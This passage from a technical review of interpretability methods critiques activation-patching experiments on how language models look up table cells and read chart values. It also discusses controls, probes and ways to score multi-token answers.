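Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three retrieval mechanisms, which they call positional (by position), lexical (by name) and reflexive (by pointer). They write each one as a small causal model with a single intermediate variable, which determines the answer. A researcher can calculate each causal model's answer after a patch and compare it with the language model's answer.

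Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the strong earlier evidence for the positional mechanism came from short lists and doesn't carry over to the middle of longer ones. A model might therefore appear to rely on position in a test with two columns but rely more on names in a table with twenty.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for information about position and name in individual attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. A head's attention to a token depends on how well its query matches the token's key, a vector the head computes at that token. The prompts list nine objects and the boxes they are in, followed by a question about where one object is.

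Lee and colleagues isolated position by always asking about the same object but shuffling the list. They isolated the name by keeping the order and replacing the queried object, for example jam with a pen, in both the list and the question. In Llama, position usually occupied two or three dimensions of the queries and keys, and the name nine or ten. Changing either part shifted some of the attention to another box, and changing both shifted most of it. Changing random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The heads they examined therefore used both position and name.

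### Fixed counterfactuals in the MIB benchmark

Two methods are hard to compare if each uses its own prompts, because the choice of counterfactual affects the result. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a benchmark for interpretability methods in which every prompt has a fixed set of counterfactuals, so all methods use the same pairs. The benchmark's four tasks are the John and Mary task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

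The multiple-choice questions include a test that distinguishes address (the position of the correct choice) from content (its letter). The counterfactual can change the position, the letters that label the choices, or both. Suppose the original choices are labelled A, B, C and D, and the fourth is correct, while the counterfactual choices are labelled P, Q, R and S, and the second is correct. After a patch from the counterfactual run into the original run, the answer B means that the patch transferred the position, Q means that it transferred the letter, and D means that it transferred neither.

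Mueller and colleagues tried several ways of finding the part of a vector that holds each kind of information. One of these, distributed alignment search, learns which directions in the vector to exchange. On easy science questions, this produced the predicted answer in the following share of cases, at the best layer for each:

| Model | Position | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 94% |
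| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 99% |

Exchanging the whole vector also worked at some layers but did poorly on average, because it moves the position and the letter together. The result of patching a whole residual vector is therefore likely to mean different things at different layers, as it did in the request-patching experiments.

In the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues also compared counterfactual activations with averages as replacements when finding circuits for the task about John and Mary in GPT-2 small. They scored each method by the gap between its circuits and the full model across circuits of many sizes, with 0 as a perfect match. One fast method scored 0.03 with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with averages, while random circuits scored 0.75. The comparison gives counterfactuals an advantage because the evaluation also used counterfactual activations.

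### Donors with different tokens and random heads

A patch can change the answer for reasons other than the one the researcher is testing. It may carry over a particular token or merely disturb the model. Two controls check for these possibilities.

The first is a donor prompt that shares no relevant tokens with the recipient. The small tables already have different values. If the donor also has different row and column names, a patch that still moves the address can't depend on those names. Sen Sharma and colleagues used lists with no items in common, and also tested donor lists that contained no correct answer. Copying the filter heads' queries from these runs still selected the right item in the recipient's list 80% of the time. The queries must contain the category, since there was no answer to copy. In a table experiment, the researcher could leave the donor's queried cell empty.

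The second control patches equally many random heads at the same positions. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used both controls with the patterns ABA and ABB. Models often fail to continue such a pattern after a single example but succeed after ten. Wessel copied the outputs of heads that seem to carry the rule from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. The table gives the accuracy for ABA:

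| Model | No patch | Donor with shared words | Donor with different words | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 30.0% |

In Llama, the donor with different words helped as much as the one with shared words, so the patched heads seem to carry the rule independently of the words. In Gemma, the donor with different words produced (54.0 − 16.5) / (70.5 − 16.5) = 69% of the improvement from the donor with shared words, and in Qwen it produced 52%. Some of what these heads carry in Gemma and Qwen therefore depends on the particular words. Without this control, all three models would have appeared to transfer an abstract rule.

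Random heads are also a useful comparison when a researcher switches heads off. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the 79 filter heads from reading the list at the end of the prompt, accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5%. Blocking 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. Oh and Demberg kept only 38 of the 672 heads in Gemma 2 9B and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The model still chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 34% when they kept 38 random heads, which is about the rate expected from guessing among three objects.

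In Wessel's experiment, random heads raised Llama's accuracy from 59.5% to 66.5%, so a seven-point improvement from selected heads would have been weak evidence that those heads carry the rule.

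## A study of table cell lookup and what its prompts allow it to conclude

Zhang and colleagues used row and column counterfactuals to study how language models find a cell in a table. They concluded that a model first matches the names in the question with the table's headers, then finds the cell by counting the bars between columns, and then passes the cell's value to the end of the prompt. Some of their experiments support parts of this account, but others depend on details that the paper leaves unclear, such as whether the question comes before or after the table.

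### The tables and the three stages

Each of the 500 tables has 4 to 20 rows and 4 to 20 columns. The first column holds the row names, and every other column holds words from its own category, so no value occurs in two columns. Each prompt contains a question about one cell, such as the element for the director.

Zhang and colleagues divided each prompt into 15 regions. Some contain the parts that matter for the lookup: the two names in the question, the headers they refer to, the correct cell and the counterfactual cell. The others contain the text in between. They changed only the column or only the row in the question, then patched the residual stream of one region at a time, at every layer.

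In Qwen3-4B, patches at the names in the question had large effects in layers 1 to 16. In layers 17 to 23, the effects moved to the correct cell. From layer 24 onwards, they faded. Zhang and colleagues read this as three stages and assigned layers to each stage in all five models:

| Model | Correct answers | Matching names | Finding the cell | Passing on the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 38.8% | 1–12 | 13–18 | 19–28 |
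| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 1–16 | 17–23 | From 24 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.0% | 1–26 | 27–46 | 47–64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.8% | 1–11 | 12–14 | 15–28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 1–12 | 13–15 | 16–32 |

Zhang and colleagues don't mention dropping the prompts that a model answers wrongly. If they kept these prompts, many of the pairs for Qwen3-0.6B would have no correct answer in the clean run to restore.

The fading in the last stage can't include the final position, because a patch there after the last layer always restores the clean answer. In the Llama models, the scores at the final token approach 1 in the late layers.

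To study the last stage more closely, Zhang and colleagues patched single heads at the final position, using questions that differed in both row and column. Heads with positive scores became common from layer 24, and three of them attended strongly to the correct cell in over 70% of the prompts. This fits the idea that these heads copy the cell's value, but the scores alone couldn't establish it. Both runs had the same table, so a head that carried the cell's address could also have restored the answer.

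### Whether the question or the table comes first

The paper formally defines the prompt with the table before the question, but its printed sample has the question first, then the table, then the word "Answer".

If the table comes before the question, every patch at a table position must score 0 because of the causal mask. The Qwen models show effects at the correct cell, which define the middle stage, so the question must come first.

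Another result requires the opposite order, with the table before the question. Zhang and colleagues identified heads that attend from the row name in the question to the matching row header in the table, and a head can attend only to earlier positions.

| Result | Order it requires |
|---|---|
| Patches at the correct cell have an effect (Qwen) | Question first |
| Heads attend from the question to the table's headers | Table first |
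| Patches at table positions have almost no effect (Llama) | Guaranteed with the table first, a finding only with the question first |

The experiments may have used different prompts, since Qwen3-4B's accuracy without any intervention is 90.0% on the benchmark, 94.4% in one later experiment and 72.6% in another. The paper doesn't explain the differences. A patch at a table position could also have an effect when the table comes first if the code copied activations between different cells, such as from the clean answer's cell to the counterfactual answer's cell.

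If the question did come first, the middle stage has a second explanation. Sen Sharma and colleagues found signs that, when the question comes first, a model checks each item as it processes it and marks the one that matches. A patch at the correct cell could transfer such a mark. The model would then have identified the cell while processing it, without working out its coordinates at a later stage.

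The comparison between the two model families also depends on whether the table or the question comes first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Qwen models store intermediate results at the table's tokens, while Llama models retrieve the value directly from the end of the prompt. But any model would produce near-zero scores like Llama's if the table came first. The difference in scores is evidence of a difference between the families only if both received the question first.

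### Which direction, and which token

The patching direction in the method section doesn't fit the effect score. The reported values make it more plausible that clean activations were patched into the counterfactual run. If counterfactual activations had gone into the clean run, the near-zero scores at Llama's table positions would mean that each patch had destroyed the answer.

The heatmaps then show which activations are sufficient to restore the answer. They don't show which are necessary.

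The logit-difference formula doesn't specify which token it scores when an answer has several. It subtracts the logit of the counterfactual answer from that of the clean answer, but the task definition treats an answer as a sequence of tokens. The data appendix doesn't require answers to be single tokens, and the sample table contains words such as "documentary", "Cashmere" and "Amethyst", which may each have more than one.

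The obvious choice is the first token, but this would leave the rest of the word untested, and two different words could share a first token. In the row counterfactual, the two answers could be the same word, because they come from the same column and the appendix rules out repeated values only between columns. The printed sample has no repeats within a column, but one sample can't establish this for all 500 tables.

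These problems make individual scores less reliable, but they probably didn't create the general pattern, in which the effects begin at the question and end at the final token. They don't affect the experiments that measure accuracy, because those require the complete answer to match.

### Row heads and column heads

To find the heads that match row names, Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention each head pays from the row name in the question to the correct row header, and subtracted its average attention to the other row headers. They took the 20 heads with the highest scores, 19 of which are in layers 1 to 16, and set their outputs to zero. They did the same for columns. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

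| Heads switched off | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 94.4% |
| 20 row heads | 5.2% |
| 20 column heads | 87.8% |
| Random heads | 80.6% |

The appendix gives 5.8% instead of 5.2% for the row heads, which makes no practical difference. The model clearly needs these heads.

It is less clear what the model needs these heads for. If they only selected the row, switching them off should mostly produce answers from the correct column but the wrong row. Such answers made up 29.4% of the total, compared with 11.0% when random heads were switched off. About 65% of the answers were wrong in some other way. The heads may therefore do more than select a row, or setting them to zero may damage the model more generally. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) found that the heads most active on table tasks largely coincide with known retrieval heads, which copy information from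 the prompt to the output in many other tasks.

Switching off the column heads had little effect, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that models find columns in some way other than matching names. Redundancy could also explain the small effect. If more than 20 heads can match the column name, the remaining ones can make up for those that are switched off, as in the OR case that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

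The wording of the question could also contribute. In the printed sample, the column name comes before the row name, so only the vectors at the row name can contain information about both. Heads that read from the row name may matter more because that name comes last. Putting the row name first in some of the questions would test this.

As a second piece of evidence for the first stage, Zhang and colleagues compared the vector of each name in the question with the vectors of all the headers. In the early layers, the most similar header was almost always the correct one. But the question repeats the header word for word. If the tokens are the same in both places, their vectors are identical before the first layer, because these models use rotary encoding and add no position vector. High similarity in the early layers is therefore no evidence that the model has connected the name to the header.

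The row heads also matter for questions about several rows. When the question named 2 to 11 rows and one column, switching off the same 20 heads reduced accuracy from 81.8% to 0.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model looks up all the rows in parallel. The experiment supports the claim that the model reuses these heads, but not necessarily that it looks up the rows in parallel. The model writes its answer as a list, one token at a time, so it could find one cell, write its value and then look for the next.

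### Evidence that models count bars

The study's most distinctive claim is that the model finds a column by counting the bars in a row. Zhang and colleagues first trained linear probes to read row and column indices from the residual stream. The predicted column index rose along each row and reset to zero at the start of the next, as a counter would. The predicted row index stayed about the same within a row and increased at the line break.

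They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation that a probe predicts. At the bars, R² exceeded 0.95 in the early layers. At the cells, it became high only after layer 15, which suggests that the model computes the count at the bars and passes the result to the cells. R² at the cells also lagged behind R² at the separators in tables that used commas or HTML tags instead of bars.

At layer 17, the cell probes reached an R² of 0.954 for columns and 0.809 for rows. Zhang and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the model navigates mainly by columns, but it could be a result of the probes' targets. Each target was an index expressed as a fraction of the table's size, so row 3 of 5 and row 3 of 20 had different targets. When the model processes row 3, the text so far doesn't show how many rows will follow, but the header row has already given the number of columns.

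If the tables' heights are spread evenly from 4 to 20 rows, perfect knowledge of the row number would give an R² of at most about 0.74. The reported 0.809 is higher, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues split the data at random by token. Tokens from the same table could then be in both the training and test data, and the probe could learn to recognize the table.

**Swapping rows or columns.** To test whether the count affects the answer, they kept the question the same and swapped two rows or two columns of the table. They then copied the outputs of 20 heads from the original run into the swapped run, at the position of the correct cell. They had selected the heads by how well probes could read an index from them, either at the bars or at the cells:

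| Where the probes read the index | Row heads | Column heads |
|---|---|---|
| At the bars | 0.527 | 0.958 |
| At the cells | 0.006 | 0.025 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the coordinates originate at the bars, but they describe patching both sets of heads at the cell. The experiment shows that the heads selected at the bars matter more, but it doesn't show that their outputs at the bars matter more.

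The patch may also have transferred the cell's content. Suppose row DNA contains 9 | 1 | 6, and swapping the values under FBI and CEO changes it to 9 | 6 | 1. The correct answer for column FBI then changes from 1 to 6. A patch at the second cell copies activations from a run in which that cell contained 1, so it can restore the answer 1 without transferring a column index. If the headers moved with their values, the correct answer would still be 1 after the swap, and the patch would have nothing to restore. The paper doesn't specify whether the headers moved.

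A simpler experiment gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues inserted extra bars into the row that contains the answer, either before or after the target column, and compared this with inserting random letters and digits that took up the same number of tokens. Without insertions, Qwen3-4B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly.

| Inserted text | Before the target column | After the target column |
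|---|---|---|
| Extra bars | 26.2% | 68.8% |
| Random characters | 66.5% | 68.0% |

Extra bars before the target reduced accuracy by 46.4 points, while random characters in the same place reduced it by 6.1. The result doesn't depend on patching, the choice of answer token, or the order of the question and table.

But an extra bar also changes the table. If the row DNA reads 9 | | 1 | 6, the cell under FBI is empty, and a model that reads the table correctly shouldn't answer 1. Accuracy fell partly because the model treated the bars as cell boundaries.

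The wrong answers could have provided a stricter test of whether the model counts bars. If the extra bar is at the start of the row, the 9 moves under FBI, so a model that counts bars should answer 9, while one that is merely confused could give any answer. Because the table's values are unique, the wrong answers could help distinguish these cases, but Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy for this experiment.

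Confusion is a realistic alternative. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They inserted 180 different character pairs into a prompt where the model had predicted a line break with probability 0.79. Most pairs had a moderate effect. The few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly delimiters or pieces of code, and many of them also drew attention away from the line break where the model starts counting.

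Bars inserted before the target cell can change its activations, but the causal mask prevents bars inserted after it from doing so. Inserting bars after the target is therefore only a limited control for this kind of disruption.

Inserting random characters reduced accuracy by 6.1 points before the target and 4.6 points after it, a difference of only 1.5 points, so cell length seems to matter little for counting columns. Researchers still need single-token values to score the answer with one logit and to line up the two prompts, but probably not to keep the model's column count intact. The inserted strings were only as long as the extra bars, so the result may not hold for cells with whole sentences.

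### Moving the answer by several columns

Zhang and colleagues also tried to move the answer to another column by changing activations directly. They averaged the differences between the activations of neighbouring column headers, which gave a vector v for a step of one column. They then added a multiple of v to the activations at the target column's header and the token before it, in layers 17 to 23:

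new activation = old activation + k × 8 × v

Here k is the intended number of columns, with negative values for steps to the left. Larger multiples of v moved the answer towards more distant columns. They also made separate vectors from pairs of columns that are 1, 2, 3 or 4 apart, with these effect scores:

| Columns | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the right | 0.197 | 0.454 | 0.467 | 1.079 |
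| To the left | 0.301 | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |

The interventions affect the answer, and the order of question and table can't explain this, because the researchers themselves wrote the vectors into the table positions. But the effects are far from complete, except for a shift of four columns to the right. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors of the same length.

They also conclude that the columns lie at equal distances along a straight line in the activation space. The way they computed the vectors makes this hard to test. Let m₁, m₂, ..., mₙ be the average activations of the n column headers. In the average of the differences between neighbours, all the middle terms cancel:

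((m₂ − m₁) + (m₃ − m₂) + ... + (mₙ − mₙ₋₁)) / (n − 1) = (mₙ − m₁) / (n − 1)

For tables of the same width, v therefore depends only on the first and last columns, so the columns in between could lie on a curve without changing v.

The same cancellation affects a test that adds two vectors. Adding two two-column steps gave a score of 1.238, similar to the 1.079 for a single four-column step. But (m₃ − m₁) + (m₅ − m₃) equals m₅ − m₁ wherever the columns lie, so the sum should be close to the single vector.

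Zhang and colleagues also analyzed the queries and keys of the 20 attention heads. They averaged the queries for each queried column and the keys of the cells in each column, gave both column numbers as positions, and computed how well they matched. The scores were highest when the two columns were the same, but Zhang and colleagues had selected the heads for this property. Rotary encoding also makes the match depend on the distance between positions, so queries and keys can match best at distance zero even if they contain no column information. The model uses token positions rather than column numbers.

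In the Llama models, the scores for matching columns were negative, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as the heads suppressing columns. Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so a negative score doesn't reduce attention if the other scores are lower.

### Row and column features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues found related information in another model using a different method. They looked for features, which are directions in activation space that a separate network learns without labels. On 20 artificial tables with bars between the cells, some features responded at the bars of a particular column, and others at the first bar of a particular row.

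This supports the idea that models represent row and column numbers at the bars. The evidence came from a different developer's model and didn't depend on a question, a counterfactual or the choice of an answer token. But Gurnee and colleagues report no interventions on these features, so their results don't show that the model uses them to look up cells.

Their results also cast doubt on the idea that models represent row and column indices along a straight line. In larger tables, the indices formed curves like the one they found for the number of characters in a line, which they studied in more detail. A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisted curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. A linear probe can therefore fit well even if the model doesn't represent a quantity along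 a straight line, so the R² of 0.954 for columns in Qwen3-4B doesn't show that the model represents columns that way.

### Cell-like binding with single-token values

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies a similar task with prompts that follow the rules on tokens and unique values more closely. The prompts began as small tables, each with three entities (people or objects) and four relations, such as the city where a person was born and the city where they live now. All names and values are single tokens, and each of the 12 values belongs to exactly one entity and relation. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the tables as short stories, 1,000 for each of five topics.

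Dai and colleagues used a regression method to find the few directions in the activations that best predict the entity's index and the relation's index. In Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, two to five directions were enough for an almost perfect fit at the values' positions in layer 15. Plotted along the two main directions, the values formed a grid much like the cells of a table.

They asked questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" to test whether the models use this grid. In the story, Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, so the answer is Berlin. The question doesn't name the relation, so the model has to infer it from the example. But in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the question contains both headers, and the model can match them directly.

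Three interventions changed the answers:

- **Moving a value.** They shifted the activation of a value in the story, such as Berlin, to different points of the grid. Its logit was highest near its own cell and fell as the activation moved away.
- **Disturbing the grid.** Changing the values' activations along the grid's directions reduced accuracy, while changing them along random directions had little effect.
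- **Changing an index.** They shifted the relation index of the example, Perm, to the next relation. This lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of Jose's value for the next relation.

The grid also appeared when Dai and colleagues gave the models the original tables instead of the stories, and changing an index in the question had the same kind of effect. The results are therefore evidence that both model families encode separate information about rows and columns.

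Dai and colleagues' stories contain no bars, so their results don't support counting bars as the only source of this information. They also changed the order of the values for the second and third entities but kept each relation's original index. A mapping fitted on either set of stories still predicted the indices in the other, with an R² of about 0.8, so the index isn't simply the order of the words. The meaning of the relations also plays a part, since values with similar relations had similar positions in the grid. A model may use bars in a table and other cues in a story to arrive at a similar representation.

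The first intervention is also relevant to the near-zero scores for Llama. Changing activations at the values in the story changed Llama 3 8B Instruct's answer, so the model does use information stored there. Patching between two questions about the same table can't detect such information when the table comes first.

Dai and colleagues also patched single heads, with a counterfactual that changes the address of the answer but not the answer itself:

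| | Sean was born in, lives in | Jose was born in, lives in | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Phoenix, Perm | Austin, Berlin | Sean to Perm, Jose to | Berlin |
| Counterfactual | Perm, Phoenix | Berlin, Austin | Sean to Perm, Jose to | Berlin |

The two prompts have the same question and the same answer, Berlin, but Berlin is Jose's home in the original and his birthplace in the counterfactual. If a head at the final position carries the relation's index, copying its output from the counterfactual run into the original run should make the model look up Jose's birthplace. That is Austin in the original, so the logit of Berlin should fall. Copying the output of a head that carries only the word Berlin should not lower that logit. Zhang and colleagues' patches of single heads couldn't distinguish these two cases.

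The heads with the highest scores were mostly in the middle layers. Replacing their outputs with averages reduced accuracy much more than doing the same to random heads. The score divides the change in Berlin's logit by the original logit, so a patch that raises all logits equally would change the score. Using the logit difference between Berlin and Austin would avoid this problem, and the prompts already allow it because both are single tokens.

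## Measuring effects when a value needs several tokens

Subtracting Austin's logit from Berlin's works because each city's name is one token. Long numbers, drug names and most technical terms need several tokens. To study them, a researcher has to replace the single logit used to score the answer, the single position that is patched, or both.

### Scoring the whole answer

In teacher forcing, the model doesn't write its own answer. The researcher appends a candidate answer to the prompt and records the probability that the model assigns to each of its tokens, given everything before it. *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, which studies how models read whole numbers from bar charts, adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. For an answer with tokens a₁, a₂, ..., the score is

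S(answer) = log P(a₁ | prompt) + log P(a₂ | prompt, a₁) + ...

The margin M in a run is the score of the clean answer minus the score of the counterfactual answer. The study rescales it in the same way as the effect score:

R = (M_patch − M_counterfactual) / (M_clean − M_counterfactual)

For one-token answers, R equals the effect score, because a token's log-probability is its logit minus a term shared by the whole vocabulary, and this term cancels in the margin.

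Suppose the clean answer is 512, the counterfactual answer is 517, and the model writes one digit at a time. This table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Run | 5 | 1 after 5 | 2 after 51 | 7 after 51 | S(512) | S(517) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.43 | −2.51 | 2.08 |
| Counterfactual | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −2.51 | −0.43 | −2.08 |
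| Patched | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.72 | −2.11 | 1.39 |

The restoration is R = (1.39 + 2.08) / (2.08 + 2.08) = 0.83. The first two digits add the same amount to both scores, so the whole margin comes from the third digit. A logit difference at the end of the prompt would have been zero in all three runs.

The sum can still be low for a patch at the final colon, even if the colon held the right address when the model predicted the first digit. The model predicts the third digit two positions later, and the patch can affect that prediction only if later positions read from the colon. They may not if the model looks up the column again for each digit. Patching the column name in the question avoids this problem, because all the answer positions can read from it.

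Patching the answer positions is risky because the patch can copy part of the answer along with the computation. If the answers were 512 and 817, for example, the donor run could contain a 5 where the recipient run contains an 8. The chart study patches only positions in the image and the prompt.

The later digits of 512 and 817 are also weaker evidence about the lookup. Once the researcher has supplied the 8, the model may complete 817 by copying the rest of that number from the table, even in the clean run. Reporting the margin for each token shows which tokens produce the difference.

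Some researchers still score only the first token, as *Reason to Rote* (2025) does in a study of memorization, after patching showed that the last prompt position matters most. It also cites earlier evidence that models predict the first token of a name about as accurately as the full name. Scoring only the first token is reasonable only when the answers' first tokens differ. For one of its tasks, the study adds the answers to the tokenizer's vocabulary so that each is a single token. A new token has no meaning to a model before training, so this option suits researchers who train the model themselves.

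### Answers of unequal length

Every additional token lowers the summed log-probability, because no probability exceeds 1. If a model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.8, a two-digit answer scores −0.45 and a three-digit answer −0.67. When one answer is the beginning of the other, as with 51 and 512, the longer one can never score higher. Adding the token that ends the answer, such as a line break, to both sequences solves this prefix problem.

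A constant length penalty doesn't change R, because it shifts all three margins equally and cancels. But a patch that damages the model lowers the probability of every token, which costs the longer answer more. Suppose the clean and counterfactual margins are 4 and −4, and a patch breaks the computation so badly that each of the ten digits gets a probability of 0.1 at every step:

| Clean answer | Counterfactual answer | Margin after the patch | R |
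|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 987 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 512 | 98 | −2.30 | 0.21 |
| 98 | 512 | 2.30 | 0.79 |

The same damage looks like a weak effect or a strong one, depending on which answer is shorter.

Dividing each score by its number of tokens doesn't reliably correct for length. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared two-token singular verbs with their one-token plurals. After the early stages of training, the average log-probability was always higher for the two-token form, probably because the second half of a word is easy to predict from the first. If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the word's probability is 0.09, but averaging gives it the same score as a single token with probability 0.3. *Under the Influence* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the tokenizer splits "only" but not "even", so averaging favours "even" for reasons unrelated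 to grammar.

Other corrections come from multiple-choice benchmarks. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of characters, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and subtracting the answer's log-probability without the question, which removes a preference for answers that are likely regardless of the question. But *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that this subtraction and a correction for token length both helped when the shorter option was correct and hurt when the longer one was. The average gain was small or negative.

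It is safer to choose answer pairs with the same number of tokens. Dividing by length then makes no difference, because the token count cancels in R.

### Reading values from bar charts

In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3.5 8B read the height of one bar in a chart with up to three series. One counterfactual raises or lowers the bar by one axis step of 5 or 10 units. First-token scoring would often fail here, for example in Qwen when the bar rises from 21 to 26.

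The researchers used 500 pairs of charts for each type of change, keeping only pairs in which both models read both charts correctly and the two answers differed. They copied image tokens from the original chart into the run on the altered chart, at the point where the tokens enter the language model. The table gives the average R for two parts of the same bar.

| Patched region | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3.5 8B |
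|---|---|---|
| The part that changed, around the top | 0.783 | 0.936 |
| The part that stayed the same | 0.328 | 0.490 |

Patching more tokens can raise R because it restores more of the original run, but here the changed part covered fewer tokens on average than the unchanged part (22 against 53 in Qwen, and 5 against 11 in InternVL). Among pairs where the changed part covered no more tokens than the unchanged part, the difference in R was still about 0.45 in Qwen and 0.44 in InternVL. This supports the conclusion that the models read the value mainly from the top of the bar. The unchanged part still has an effect, possibly because the image encoder has already mixed information from neighbouring regions.

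The study doesn't clip R to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping would bias the average. If a patch has no real effect and two pairs score −0.2 and 0.2 by chance, their average is 0, but clipping the negative score raises it to 0.1. Without clipping, pairs with tiny denominators can dominate the average, so the researchers checked that no denominator was below 10⁻⁶ in absolute value. That threshold excludes denominators that are almost zero but still allows small ones. Requiring both models to answer both charts correctly probably gives more protection.

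The answers range from 2 to 55, so the two answers in a pair can have different numbers of tokens. For example, if a bar rises from 7 to 12, the answer becomes one token longer in Qwen. This is unlikely to explain the main result, since both regions use the same pairs, but it could affect individual scores.

Whole-answer scores can also compare more than two candidates. In another experiment, the recipient chart might show a bar of 20. One donor chart has a taller bar and the answer 25, and the other has an axis with doubled numbers and the answer 40. A model that combines the taller bar with the doubled axis should answer 50, which it couldn't copy from either donor. After the researchers patched in the bar from the first donor and the axis from the second, the combined answer scored highest among the four candidates in 99.6% of cases for InternVL and 90.8% for Qwen. All the candidates lie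 between 11 and 90, so each has two digits and the length bias doesn't arise. However, the percentages measure a choice among four numbers, and the models might have written something else if left to answer freely.

### Patching a name that spans several positions

Patching only a name's last subword limits the patch to one position, however long the name is. This assumes that the model has already combined the name's subwords at that position, which is not true in the first layers or for some names.

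Patching all the subwords together removes this assumption but doesn't show which one carries the information. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* patches the whole name in prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with Bill Gates as the counterfactual. It freezes the vectors of the whole name after a given layer and looks for the earliest layer at which the model still answers correctly. That layer averaged 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B.

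In a second, stricter test, the researchers inserted the name's vectors from that layer into all later layers, but used the counterfactual name's vectors in the earlier layers. Llama then failed to give the correct answer in 44.5% of cases, and Qwen in 56%. Later positions had probably already received information from the counterfactual name. A whole-span patch in one layer can therefore score low even if the name's vectors already contain the fact.

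Both methods are easier to interpret when the two names have the same number of tokens. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* selects counterfactual names that match the originals in type, token count and position. It avoids the output problem by keeping only prompts with single-token answers, 2,000 per model. The chart study also matches token counts and positions when it changes a name in the question, which is easy because its names are invented words such as "Bebe" and "Cag". With real names, the researcher has to discard every name without a partner of equal length, and the remaining names may not be typical.

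Padding adds meaningless tokens to the shorter prompt. If the clean question names FBI and the counterfactual names HIV (H + IV), one padding token at the start of the clean prompt lines up everything from the end of the name onwards:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | padding | Row | DNA | , | column | FBI | : |
| Counterfactual | Row | DNA | , | column | H | IV | : |

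The earlier tokens no longer line up, but they are the same in both prompts, so they don't need patching. If the software masks the padding correctly, no other position can attend to it, and the model computes the same result as it would without padding. Padding then only amounts to counting positions from the end, and H still has no counterpart in the clean prompt.

Masking mistakes are common enough to matter. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (*Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, 2025) point out that leaving out the attention mask in Hugging Face's software makes a model treat padding as real text. They simulated this error by putting up to 128 unmasked padding tokens before the prompts of ten models. The activations shifted most in Llama 2 7B and 13B and in two small Qwen models, while the Gemma models were fairly robust. When asked whether it was human, Llama 2 7B returned an empty response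 with 8 padding tokens and nonsense with 16. A researcher can detect this error by running the clean prompt with and without padding and comparing the logits, which should agree up to rounding.

### Combining examples of different lengths

Matching two prompts still leaves the problem of averaging over hundreds of prompts with different lengths. Zhang and colleagues used 15 named regions for this in their table study. Haklay and colleagues developed a general version, called a schema, for finding circuits. A schema divides every prompt into the same named spans in the same order, so "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both belong to the subject span.

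The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much each connection between two components, at particular token positions, affects the answer. Patching millions of connections one by one would take too long, so the method multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output score.
2. Add up the estimates for all connections that link the same components in the same spans, and average the sums over the examples.
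3. Build a circuit from the strongest connections. To test it on a prompt, translate each span back into that prompt's tokens.

Haklay and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B on up to three tasks, including the sentences about John and Mary. Circuits that distinguish positions needed far fewer connections to reproduce the model's answers than circuits that ignore position. In the greater-than task, they needed orders of magnitude fewer.

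Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote schemas and assigned the tokens to spans. The assignments used in the main experiments met the formal rules for 92% to 100% of examples and matched a human's assignments for 82% to 100% of spans. When Claude was also told which tokens mattered most to the model under study, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human schemas.

The choice of spans affects the result. In the greater-than task, the human schema separates the century from the last two digits of the start year, but Claude's schema without the extra information puts all four digits in one span. Small circuits based on it were less faithful. Summing effects within a span hides differences between its tokens, just as summing over a whole prompt does. The sum can also differ from the effect of patching the whole span at once, because one subword may matter only in combination with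 another.

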